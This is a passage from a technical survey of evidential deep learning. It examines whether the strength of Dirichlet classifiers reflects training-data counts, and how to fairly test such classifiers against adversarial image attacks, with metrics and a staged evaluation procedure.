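The α that minimises this depends on f and not on N, so seven heads in ten flips and 700 heads in 1,000 lead to the same Dirichlet. This is true of any fixed loss that scores one label at a time, including the original evidential loss with its penalty on wrong evidence.

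### What a penalty changes

A KL penalty on all the evidence, with weight λ, keeps S finite. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the exact optimum for expected cross-entropy with this penalty. Their result covers Posterior Networks, and also reverse-KL Prior Networks on familiar inputs, where β = 1/λ. If ηₖ(x) is the true probability of class k for input x, the optimum is

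αₖ = 1 + β · ηₖ(x), so S = K + β

The same derivation gave Dir(51, 51, 1) for an input with two equally likely labels, and it does not use the number of training examples.

Shen and colleagues assume unlimited data, a network that can represent any function of the input, and training that reaches the global minimum. For the coin, the same algebra works with a finite number of flips if we replace η with the observed share of heads. The next table compares the result with Bayesian updating from a flat Dirichlet, for samples that are half heads.

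| Flips | Bayesian updating | Standard deviation | Training loss, β = 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(6, 6) | 0.139 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 |
| 100 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | Dir(5001, 5001) | 0.005 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 |

The trained learner's output matches the Bayesian posterior only when the number of flips equals β. The learner is overconfident with fewer flips and underconfident with more. After a single flip that lands heads, it outputs Dir(101, 1), which puts the chance of heads at 0.99. The Bayesian posterior is Dir(2, 1), which puts it at 0.67.

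The discrepancy arises because a Bayesian counts the flat prior once, so the flips eventually outweigh it. As Bengs and colleagues point out, the training loss adds the penalty to every example, so the pull towards the flat Dirichlet grows as fast as the data. Setting λ = 1/N would restore the Bayesian answer for the coin. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall as N grows, but object that someone outside the learner would still control its uncertainty. Setting λ = 1/N causes another problem with photographs, because with 50,000 training images the optimum gives every familiar image 50,000 units of evidence, as if all the photographs were flips of the same coin.

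Bengs and colleagues had also proposed two theorems about penalised losses. They claimed that too large a λ stops the distribution from shrinking to a point, and that too small a λ makes it a point from the start. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs use zero as the differential entropy of a single point, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, a single point has an infinite penalty, so the theorem about small λ fails. The conclusion about large λ still holds, and for losses that fit Shen and colleagues' formula it extends to every positive λ.

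In the 2022 paper's simulation, the entropy of the best distribution for a fair coin with λ = 1 fell from 9.6 bits after ten flips to 3.2 bits after 100,000 (computed over 1,000 bins). The simulation is therefore not evidence that uncertainty stays constant. The entropy values match a calculation that counts the penalty once for the whole sample, which makes the procedure resemble Bayesian updating.

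Shen and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They drew training sets of different sizes from real data and measured the average mutual information on a held-out test set. Accuracy rose with the size of the training set, but mutual information stayed almost constant. The same happened with artificial clusters of points in two dimensions.

The penalty also distorts aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose there are ten classes and an image's class is never in doubt, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. With unlimited data, the epistemic uncertainty should be zero as well. The optimum gives these values instead:

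| λ | S | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The largest possible total uncertainty is 2.30, so with λ = 0.1 the classifier would estimate substantial class noise where there is none. Shen and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changes with λ.

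The formula does not exactly describe the original evidential classifier. Shen and colleagues analyse a squared-error loss that penalises the whole Dirichlet, and they give its optimum, but not in closed form. The original penalty exempts the correct class, so when an image's class is unmistakable, the amount of evidence for it depends on how long training continues.

### Whether a different loss could work

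These results leave open whether someone could design a better loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) approached this question through proper scoring rules in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. A loss is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. The log loss is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% should say 70%.

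Bengs and colleagues extended the definition to distributions over probabilities. Let Q be what someone believes about the class probabilities and R what they report. The expected loss averages first over lists of probabilities p drawn from Q, and then over labels drawn from p:

average over p from Q of Σₖ pₖ L(R, k) = Σₖ mₖ L(R, k)

where m is the mean of Q. The equality holds because the sum is linear in p, and it means that only the mean of the belief affects the expected loss.

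Suppose one person knows nothing about a coin and believes Dir(1, 1). Another has seen 99 heads and 99 tails and believes Dir(100, 100). Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5, so if the loss compares a report with a single label, any given report has the same expected loss for both people. If reporting Dir(1, 1) is strictly better than reporting Dir(100, 100) for the first person, it is also strictly better for the second. Such a loss therefore cannot make reporting their true belief the uniquely best choice for both people.

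Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that certain losses are not even proper in the weaker sense. One of its cases covers nearly continuous losses that fall exactly when the mean probability of the observed class rises. This case seems too broad. With two classes, the squared error of the predictive mean meets the condition, yet an honest report minimises it, as does every other report with the same mean. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their cases don't cover every loss, and conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable one. The failure of strict propriety doesn't depend on the case that seems too broad.

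The result depends on training from individual labels. Shen and colleagues note that it does not cover ensemble distillation, because that method compares the predicted Dirichlet with many lists of class probabilities. The result also would not cover a loss that accounted for the amount of data or scored several labels together. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences the uncertainty estimate.

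### A reference for the right amount of uncertainty

Unlike the coin, a neural network has no obvious Bayesian answer to compare against. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "reference distribution" instead. It would come from training an ordinary network on each of many training sets of the same size, drawn from the same source. For any input, the networks' predictions form a distribution over class probabilities. If they vary widely, the training data don't determine the class probabilities precisely, and a Dirichlet classifier should report a similarly wide distribution.

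Jürgens and colleagues don't regard this as the one true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. It also measures only variation between networks. If they all extrapolate in the same wrong way, the reference is narrow even though the prediction is poor.

Three proven results apply to Dirichlet classifiers. With the log loss and no penalty, the minimum is not unique, because many different parameters give the same class probabilities. If the expected loss is convex and the network can represent any function, one way to minimise the loss is to predict a distribution concentrated at a single point for every training input. With a KL penalty, the prediction differs from the reference for at least one combination of λ and input.

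The result about the penalty is weak because it doesn't rule out a well-chosen λ that matches the reference almost everywhere. Shen and colleagues' formula gives a better reason for doubt, because at the optimum S is the same for all familiar inputs, but the reference should be narrower where training examples are plentiful.

Jürgens and colleagues also ran a simulation with two classes and a single numeric input x. The true probability of one class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and training examples came only from x between 0 and 0.5. They estimated the reference by drawing 100 new training sets and training a small network on each. They compared the reference with Dirichlet networks of the same design, trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

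Networks trained with expected cross-entropy and no penalty gave distributions close to a single point. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no training data. The mismatch appeared at every sample size, and varying λ between 0 and 0.5 barely changed the overall pattern.

Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks from different starting weights on the same 1,000 examples. With the log loss, the concentration parameters varied widely between runs. With expected cross-entropy, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. Adding a penalty greatly reduced both problems, so they see it mainly as a way to stabilise training. They describe it as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data.

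### Replies to the criticism

Jürgens and colleagues themselves defend Dirichlet classifiers on the ground that many uses require only ranking inputs by uncertainty. A classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs if it gives them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, whatever the values. Someone can choose a threshold on held-out data without believing that an S of 110 stands for 100 observations.

Shen and colleagues explain how such a ranking can arise without a faithful measure of uncertainty. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), then −ln S is the "energy" that an existing family of OOD detectors uses. Designers of these detectors train an ordinary classifier to have low energy on familiar inputs and high energy on outliers, and they set the target levels by hand. Training a Prior Network is nearly the same, with targets of S = K + β for familiar inputs and S = K for outliers. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with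 four sets of unfamiliar images, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 consistently improved detection. This makes sense if λ controls the gap between the two target levels, but λ would then be a poor measure of how much evidence a label provides.

The loss doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. Without outliers, it sets a target for S only on the training inputs. Shen and colleagues tested Belief Matching, which uses the penalised cross-entropy loss without outliers or a density model, on the two-dimensional clusters. It could not distinguish the region with data from the region without. Among familiar inputs, the optimum has the same strength for common and rare kinds, so any difference in strength between them must come from something other than the loss.

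Defenders can reply that the architecture or the outliers supply the missing information, though the architecture of a Posterior Network doesn't guarantee this. Doubling the data would double the evidence if the estimated density around the input stayed the same. But the encoder and density model train on a loss whose optimum doesn't depend on N, the number of training examples, and they can cancel the doubling by spreading the examples out in the latent space.

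Density models and training with outliers helped on the two-dimensional clusters, where they mattered more than the exact choice of loss. On photographs, neither had a clear advantage over Belief Matching. Shen and colleagues found that density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions, and that training with outliers is sensitive to the architecture.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues distil an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a random 80% of the training data. Distillation methods, including this one, outperformed the other Dirichlet methods at detecting unfamiliar and misclassified images, especially on CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues also report that, with their method, epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, as it should.

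This approach relies on the networks agreeing on familiar inputs and disagreeing on unfamiliar ones as data accumulate. Using 80% subsets also affects the size of the uncertainty, because the subsets overlap heavily. For a coin, estimates from random 80% subsets have only half the standard deviation of estimates from fresh full-size samples. Random halves would give the same standard deviation as the fresh samples. Neural networks may not follow this rule exactly, but the way the uncertainty changes with more data is probably more reliable than its size.

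In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) replace probability with possibility theory, which they claim gives a firmer link to epistemic uncertainty. A possibility function assigns each option a plausibility between 0 and 1, with 1 for the most plausible. The values don't have to sum to 1, so total ignorance is represented by giving every option a plausibility of 1.

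Ni and colleagues treat a set of network weights as less plausible the higher its training loss. A prediction for an input is then as plausible as the most plausible set of weights that produces it. Plausibility defined this way does depend on the amount of data. If an image has 1,000 near-duplicates in the training set, changing its prediction would usually raise the loss on all of them, so alternative predictions would be implausible.

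Computing that plausibility would require retraining the network for every possible prediction. Ni and colleagues therefore assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training image without affecting its loss on the others. The other images then no longer affect the calculation, and the plausibility of a list of probabilities p becomes proportional to pᵧ, the probability it gives to the image's label. As a result, an image with 1,000 near-duplicates has the same training target as an image with none. Ni and colleagues say they checked the assumption in experiments, and they make an exception for identical inputs with conflicting labels. But the better the assumption holds, the less the training target can reflect the amount of similar data.

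The loss also has no minimum at a finite amount of evidence for a clearly labelled image, because it keeps falling as the correct class gains evidence and the added penalty applies only to the wrong classes. The quantity defined at the start of the method is therefore closer to epistemic uncertainty than the one the network learns.

The method still ranks inputs well. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers with an AUPR of 91.7, compared with 91.2 for flexible EDL and 86.9 for an ensemble. When trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 73.3, slightly below flexible EDL at 75.4 and the ensemble at 75.1. These scores support the defence based on ranking, but they don't show that the uncertainty is the right size.

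### Checks on a trained classifier

A builder can test the two explanations of S by changing the data or the penalty. The table shows the rough predictions, where evidence means S − K.

| Change | Evidence behaves like a count | The loss fixes the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training data | about ten times the evidence | no change |
| λ ten times smaller, same data | little change | about ten times the evidence |
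| One kind of image cut by 90% | about a tenth of the evidence for that kind | no change for that kind |

The builder can train on random samples of 1%, 10% and 100% of the training set, with several sets of starting weights for each, and use the same test images throughout. If evidence behaves like a count, a log-log plot of median evidence against training-set size should be a straight line with a slope of 1. A flat line near 1/λ would mean that the designer's choice of λ determines the evidence. Plotting accuracy as well shows whether the network is still learning from the additional data.

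The number of weight updates should be the same for every training-set size. If the number of epochs is fixed instead, larger sets get more updates, and under some losses S grows with more training even without new data. Continuing to train on the smallest set will show whether S keeps rising.

To test the effect of missing data, the builder should remove most training images of one kind within a class, such as one breed in a class for all dogs. Removing most of a whole class would also change how often its label occurs, and therefore the predictive mean. If the classifier assigns at least as much evidence to test images of the rare breed as to those of the common ones, a user can't rely on vacuity to detect gaps within a class, even if it detects house numbers well.

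The most direct check is to repeat the comparison by Jürgens and colleagues. With simulated data, the builder can draw fresh training sets, train an ordinary network on each, and compare the spread of their predictions with the Dirichlet's standard deviation for each test input. With a fixed collection of photographs, random halves are a practical substitute for fresh training sets, and using a smaller network or fewer classes reduces the computation. A rank correlation between the two sets of standard deviations shows whether they order the inputs similarly, and their ratio shows whether they are similar in size. If the order agrees but the ratio is far from 1, the builder can still use the Dirichlet's standard deviations to decide which inputs to reject, but the classifier's S is not a number of examples.

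## Designing a fair test against adversarial inputs

A Dirichlet classifier can still be useful when its strength S is not a count of training examples, as long as it gives higher uncertainty to inputs it should reject than to those it should accept. Ordinary test images show how well it does this on average. An attacker looks for inputs on which it fails, so a fair test has to search for them too. The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a success for the classifier.

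### Three standards of success

After an attack, the predicted class may be right or wrong, and the classifier may accept or reject the input. Researchers use three standards, which judge these outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Robust classification | Attack detection | Error rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, accepted | success | failure | success |
| Right class, rejected | success | success | needless rejection |
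| Wrong class, rejected | failure | success | success |
| Wrong class, accepted | failure | failure | failure |

The argument for robust classification is that people still recognise the altered image. Kopetzki and colleagues argue that a meaningless change should not alter the predicted class or the uncertainty. They also argue that a classifier should still identify an unfamiliar input as unfamiliar after a small change.

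In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argue for attack detection, expecting a network to be uncertain about adversarial images because they are unlike natural ones. A warning can be useful even when the predicted class is right, because an operator may want to know that someone is tampering with the inputs.

Error rejection suits a system that can pass difficult inputs to a person or a fallback procedure. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) want a classifier to keep accepting altered inputs it classifies correctly and to assign higher uncertainty to those it misclassifies.

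These standards can conflict. A classifier whose output never changed under attack would meet the ideal that Kopetzki and colleagues describe, but its uncertainty would be identical for original and attacked images, so its AUROC for attack detection would be 50, the chance level. A classifier that made confident mistakes on every attacked image could also score 50. A detection score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy under attack.

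A reliable detector of adversarial inputs could in principle be turned into a robust classifier, according to a proof by Tramèr that Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) cite in *Attacking Bayes*. Suppose a detector accepts every original image and rejects every misclassified image within a distance ε of an original. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε/2, one can search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is within range. Any input it finds lies within ε of the original, so its predicted class must be right. The search would take far too long in practice, but Feng and colleagues conclude that claims about detection need as much scrutiny as claims about robust classification.

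If a classifier can reject inputs, an attacker who can't make it accept a mistake may still be able to make it reject nearly everything. Feng and colleagues attacked Bayesian neural networks that were meant to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and the networks rejected most of the familiar images.

### Swapping the concentration parameters

An attack can change a Dirichlet classifier's prediction without changing its measured uncertainty. For example, if it changes the Dirichlet parameters from (28, 1, 1) to (1, 28, 1), the predicted class changes, but predictive entropy, mutual information, differential entropy and vacuity stay the same because they don't depend on the order of the classes. No threshold on these measures could separate the two outputs.

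This doesn't prove that an attacker can find a small change to the image that produces the swapped output. Malinin and Gales argue that finding one should be difficult, because the attack has to reproduce both the relative and the absolute sizes of the network's scores. But evading a threshold is easier than reproducing the original uncertainty. If a three-class detector accepts any vacuity up to 0.2, an attacker needs only an output with a strength of 15, such as (1, 13, 1). Outputs with more evidence than the original would also pass.

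Adding one to each class's evidence makes evasion even easier. In a three-class evidential model, a probability of 0.99 for one class requires a strength of at least 200, so an attack that makes the wrong class very probable also makes vacuity very low. Mutual information has a similar weakness in any Dirichlet classifier. As Smith and Gal point out, it can't exceed predictive entropy, which falls as one class becomes more probable.

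An adaptive attack searches for such outputs deliberately. Malinin and Gales tried two objectives, both of which swap the entries for the predicted class and the runner-up, then look for a change to the image that brings the output close to the swapped version:

- **Class probabilities:** minimise KL(swapped predictive mean ‖ new predictive mean).
- **Dirichlet parameters:** minimise KL(swapped Dirichlet ‖ new Dirichlet).

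Matching the Dirichlet parameters is a stricter goal than matching the class probabilities, because it also fixes the strength. But attacks that matched the class probabilities were better at changing the class and evading detection, so Malinin and Gales used only those in their main tests. They suggest that matching the parameters was less effective because two Dirichlets with sharp peaks at different corners overlap too little for the search to work well.

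A search that tries to match target Dirichlet parameters may get stuck at an output with little evidence for any class, because it can put far more weight on removing evidence for the old class than on adding evidence for the new one. For example, if a network with αₖ = exp(zₖ) outputs (28, 1, 1) and the target is (1, 28, 1), the gradients with respect to the first two scores are 109 and −3.9, so removing the old evidence gets 28 times as much weight. When the search matches class probabilities instead, the gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, and the two changes get equal weight.

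Matching class probabilities is also a weak test because it ignores strength. The outputs (1, 28, 1) and (0.1, 2.8, 0.1) have the same predictive mean, but the first has mutual information of 0.028 and the second 0.12. An attack could therefore match the target probabilities exactly and still produce an input that the detector rejects.

A more direct objective penalises the uncertainty measure that the detector uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) added a penalty of this kind to their attack on a density-based detector. For a Dirichlet classifier, the attacker could minimise

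max(zᵧ − z_w, −κ) + c · max(u(x′) − τ, 0)

over all permitted images x′. Here zᵧ is the correct class's score, z_w is the highest score among the other classes, u is the uncertainty and τ is the detector's threshold. The first term falls until the wrong class leads by a margin of κ, and the second is zero once the detector would accept the image. If the weight c is too small, the detector rejects the result, and if c is too large, the class may never change. The attacker therefore has to try several values.

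### What happened to earlier detectors

Researchers were interested in uncertainty as a defence before Dirichlet classifiers appeared. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reported that Bayesian neural networks made uncertain predictions on adversarial images and could help detect them. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about networks with dropout.

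Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker with different amounts of knowledge. The weakest didn't know that a detector was present. The second knew how the defender had trained the detector but did not have the trained version. The strongest knew the detector's method and all its parameters, and all ten detectors failed against this attacker.

One of the ten detectors rejected images whose features, taken from the network's last hidden layer, were far from those of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial images had a higher density score than their originals, because the attack had moved them closer to training images of the wrong class. A Posterior Network bases its evidence on a similar idea, so this result confirms the suspected weakness in the argument that adversarial inputs should receive little evidence.

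Another detector measured how much predictions varied over 30 passes with dropout. On MNIST, it detected 96% of the images from FGSM and another early attack, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images. It detected 75% of images from Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, even though that attack was not designed to avoid detection.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack also did badly, with the detector catching 60% of its images. They had combined the network's scores with an uncertainty calculated from its probabilities. The probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight c worked throughout the search. They then dropped the uncertainty term and looked for a change that produced the chosen wrong class under many dropout patterns at once, since the variation is low when every pass gives the same wrong answer. This attack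 succeeded 98% of the time.

Dropout did force attackers to change images more. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change had to be about five times larger, though people still couldn't see it. On MNIST, it rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to visible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the most effective of the ten defences, but it would have looked much more effective than it was if they had stopped after their first adaptive attack.

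Smith and Gal then tried the harder task of distinguishing photographs of cats and dogs, using a large network with dropout only in its final layers. They compared adversarial images with ordinary and randomly noisy ones. The table covers only attacks that changed the class and used the smaller of the two size limits. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated small steps, like PGD, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries part of each step's direction into the next.

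| Attack | Attacks that changed the class | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 56% | 47 | 50 |
| BIM | 90% | 6 | 73 |
| MIM | 92% | 4 | 67 |

Predictive entropy was far worse than chance at detecting the iterative attacks because the network was more confident about adversarial images than about ordinary ones. Flagging images with unusually low entropy would have raised the AUROC to about 95, but an attacker could avoid this rule by stopping the attack when the network's confidence was at an ordinary level. Mutual information was moderately useful, although none of the attacks tried to lower it.

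Smith and Gal didn't claim that dropout was a convincing defence. They attributed its failures to its crude approximation of the true uncertainty and expected better approximations to make networks harder to fool. Feng and colleagues later re-examined this work and other claims about Bayesian networks. They found errors in the published code and, after fixing them, found no evidence of robustness.

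They also trained new networks with several methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which requires a great deal of computation and which many researchers treat as the standard for accuracy. Simple PGD attacks defeated all of them. Attack detection also failed, even though the attacks were designed only to change the predicted class. This is strong evidence that a better approximation is not enough, at least for networks small enough to train with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

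### Metrics for accuracy and rejection

Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier gets right under attack. If the test uses several attacks, an image should count only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. For example, if one attack makes the classifier get images 1 to 3 out of ten wrong and another makes it get images 3 to 5 wrong, accuracy is 70% under each attack but robust accuracy is 50%.

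The other metrics depend on how well the classifier orders its predictions by uncertainty. Suppose two classifiers each face ten attacked images. From most to least certain, their results are:

- **Classifier A:** right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong
- **Classifier B:** wrong, wrong, right, right, right, right, right, right, right, wrong

| Metric | A | B | Better value |
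|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 70% | higher |
| AUROC for errors | 79 | 33 | higher |
| AUPR for correct predictions | 86 | 62 | higher |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 20% | 0% | higher |
| AURC | 22 | 50 | lower |
| AUGRC | 13 | 18.5 | lower |

B is right more often, but its two most confident predictions are wrong. A system that rejected uncertain inputs would do better with A.

AUROC depends on which pairs it compares. For error rejection, each pair has one wrong and one right prediction, and the wrong one should be more uncertain. A has four wrong and six right predictions, which make 24 pairs, and 19 of them are in the correct order. For attack detection, each pair has one attacked and one ordinary image, so the two kinds of AUROC aren't comparable. AUROC for attack detection also depends on whether failed attacks count. In Smith and Gal's one-step test, mutual information had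 an AUROC of 56 for all attacked images but only 50 for those whose predicted class had changed.

AUPR has a chance level equal to the share of positives. When correct predictions are the positives, chance is 60 for A and 70 for B, so B's score of 62 is worse than chance. If an attack reduces accuracy from 90% to 5%, the chance level falls from 90 to 5. AUPR would then fall sharply even if uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions as well as before. Kopetzki and colleagues use this metric and describe wrong predictions as the positives, but their scores fall almost to zero under strong attacks, which is possible only if correct predictions are the positives. Comparing each score with the accuracy at the same attack strength therefore shows whether it is better than chance.

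**Coverage at fixed risk** is the largest share of inputs a classifier can accept while keeping its error rate on them within a set limit. With a 5% limit, A can accept only two images because its third most confident prediction is wrong.

**AURC**, the area under the risk–coverage curve, averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all levels of coverage. For A, this error rate is 0 for the first two predictions, 1/3 for the first three, 1/4 for the first four, and so on, up to 4/10 for all ten. Early mistakes raise AURC more because few predictions have been accepted at that point.

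**AUGRC**, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, divides the number of accepted mistakes by the total number of inputs instead of the number accepted. This makes it less sensitive to the first few predictions. It also combines accuracy and ranking, so its range depends on accuracy. At 60% accuracy, a perfect ranking scores 8 and a random one scores 20. At 70%, they score 4.5 and 15, so B's 18.5 is worse than random.

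Real classifiers can show the same pattern as A and B. Sournac and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with a newer version with a modified KL divergence. On average across ordinary and attacked CIFAR-10 images, the newer version raised accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90% but slightly worsened AUGRC, which rose from 7.85 to 8.00.

Malinin and Gales propose a **joint success rate**, the percentage of attacks that both change the class and get past the detector. They set the threshold so that this rate equals the percentage of ordinary images the detector rejects. Suppose an attack changes the class of 80 out of 100 images. If a threshold rejects 20 of the 100 ordinary images and accepts 20 of the 80 successful attacks, the joint success rate is 20%. If the detector couldn't tell attacked images from ordinary ones, the rate would be 44%.

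A perfect attack against a useless detector gives a rate of 50%, which Malinin and Gales describe as the maximum. The rate can be higher, though, when attacked images have lower uncertainty than ordinary ones, as Smith and Gal found with predictive entropy.

A joint success rate of 20% also means rejecting one in five ordinary images, which few users would accept. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the percentage of attacks detected when the detector gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary images. This prevents a poor detector from looking useful. Detectors they trained on adversarial images had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

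### Gradient masking and ReLU evidence

A gradient attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because its gradients don't lead to the adversarial inputs that exist. The second case is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) traces masking in defences to gradients that are missing or wrong, change randomly between passes, or are too small or too large to use. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that such defences exploit weaknesses in particular attacks without removing the adversarial inputs, and it treats masking as a matter of degree.

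The formulas suggest that ReLU evidence could mask gradients. Suppose a network outputs Dirichlet parameters (28, 1, 1) because its score is 27 for the correct class and negative for the other two. With the log loss, the gradient is −0.0024 for the correct class's score and exactly zero for the others. An FGSM attack would therefore be computed only to lower the correct score, regardless of the effect on the wrong ones. An ordinary softmax network with the same class probabilities has gradients of −0.067, 0.033 and 0.033, so the attack would also take into account how the change affects the wrong scores.

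With ReLU, the attack will probably move the output closer to (1, 1, 1), leaving much less evidence for the right class and none for the wrong ones. A tester would see uncertainty rise under attack and might conclude that the classifier recognises adversarial inputs, when the attack had not searched for a confident mistake. Repeated steps might not help, because if the score for the right class also becomes negative, all the gradients are zero and PGD stops moving.

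This is inferred from the formulas rather than from experiments. It may not happen in every network, because scores depend on shared features and lowering one may raise another above zero. A tester can check by attacking the scores before they pass through the ReLU, for example by maximising a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If this attack succeeds much more often than an attack on the loss, the ReLU was masking the gradients.

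Attacks without access to the network's gradients provide another check. If they succeed where gradient-based attacks fail, that is a strong sign of gradient masking, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) likewise states that gradient-based attacks should do better than gradient-free ones when a network's gradients are sound.

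### An order for the tests

The following procedure starts with tests that take little compute and moves on to stronger ones. A classifier that fails an early test doesn't need the later ones, but passing an early test is not enough to show that it resists adversarial inputs.

1. **Fix the rules.** Choose the uncertainty measure and set thresholds that reject 1% and 5% of ordinary held-out images. Choose the size limit for changes, and assume that the attacker knows the network's weights, the measure and the thresholds.
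2. **Measure the baselines.** Test an ordinary softmax network with the same architecture. Also add random noise of the same size as the attacks, to see how much of any rise in uncertainty has nothing to do with an attacker.
3. **Run label attacks.** Start with FGSM, then use PGD and AutoAttack. Sournac and colleagues use AutoAttack as their main test and PGD with 20 and 100 steps as checks, on networks from three separate training runs. These attacks don't try to keep uncertainty low, so they can't settle whether a detector is secure.
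4. **Look for confident mistakes.** An attack that stops as soon as the class changes may leave the image close to the class boundary, where predictive entropy is high. Repeat the attack with larger values of κ, so that the wrong class has to lead by a wider margin.
5. **Run an adaptive attack.** Use the objective with a penalty on uncertainty, starting from the misclassified images found in the previous steps. Carlini and Wagner used this two-stage search against the density-based detector. For a threshold on vacuity, penalising −ln S may work better than penalising K/S, because K/S barely changes when S is large. Also try Malinin and Gales's objectives, and keep the best result for each image.
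6. **Attack without gradients.** Use Square Attack, and also try adversarial images made for a second network trained in the same way.
7. **Attack the uncertainty alone.** Raise it for images that the classifier gets right and lower it for OOD images. Kopetzki and colleagues introduced these uncertainty attacks for Dirichlet classifiers.
8. **Repeat on harder data.** MNIST can mislead. Carlini and Wagner found that one detector worked there only because the border pixels of ordinary digits are nearly always zero, while attacks changed them. It failed on CIFAR-10.

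The report should give accuracy on ordinary images, robust accuracy, and the percentage of attacked images that the classifier both misclassifies and accepts at each threshold. AUGRC and coverage at 5% risk describe the ranking across other thresholds. The tester should also check what the attack software returns when an attack fails. If it returns the original image, error-rejection metrics will compare mistakes on altered images with correct predictions on unaltered ones, which may make the mistakes look easier to detect.

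Several results suggest that the test itself is at fault:

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM changes more classes than PGD | poor step size or masked gradients | other step sizes and random starts |
| Gradient-free attacks do better than gradient attacks | masked gradients | attack the raw scores |
| Many gradients are exactly zero | ReLU evidence or rounding | attack the raw scores at higher precision |
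| Accuracy is still falling at the last step | unfinished search | more steps, until accuracy levels off |
| Some images survive changes of unlimited size | faulty attack | check the code, since the attacker could substitute a picture of another class |
| The adaptive attack does worse than a label attack | poor objective or weight c | start from the label attack's results |

A test without any of these signs may still overestimate robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a defence that shows none of the five warning signs researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test for masking, even though masked gradients are the main source of its apparent robustness.

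## How undefended and hardened Dirichlet classifiers fared under attack

The claim that Dirichlet outputs help against attacks goes back to one experiment. Sensoy and colleagues used FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on LeNet classifiers trained on MNIST and on five CIFAR-10 classes. They computed the attack from each classifier's own weights and varied the size of the change to the input. They then plotted accuracy alongside the entropy of the predictive mean, which they expressed as a percentage of its maximum.

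On MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout kept the highest accuracy under attack, but its wrong predictions still had high confidence. The evidential classifier was less accurate, but its wrong predictions had very high entropy. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, its wrong predictions were again more uncertain than those of the other methods. Sensoy and colleagues left out the deep ensemble because its training included adversarial inputs, so the comparison covers only undefended networks.

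Dropout therefore did better at robust classification on MNIST. The evidential classifier's results suggest only that a user could set a threshold to reject many of its mistakes under FGSM. Even this is uncertain, because the plots don't show how many correct predictions the same threshold would reject.

Entropy can also be high without the network detecting anything unusual. Suppose an attack cuts the evidence for a digit from 40 units to 4 and adds none for the other classes. The entropy of the predictive mean rises from 38% to 90% of its maximum, although the predicted class stays the same. Because the classifier used ReLU evidence, masked gradients may have led FGSM to produce this kind of uncertainty instead of a confident mistake.

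A similar problem arises with label smoothing, which trains a network towards softened targets, such as 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it defeats most gradient-based attacks but gives no real or stable robustness. Larger steps, restarts and different starting points broke the defence. FGSM takes one step without restarts, so testing with it can't rule out the same explanation for the evidential classifier.

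### A test of four model families

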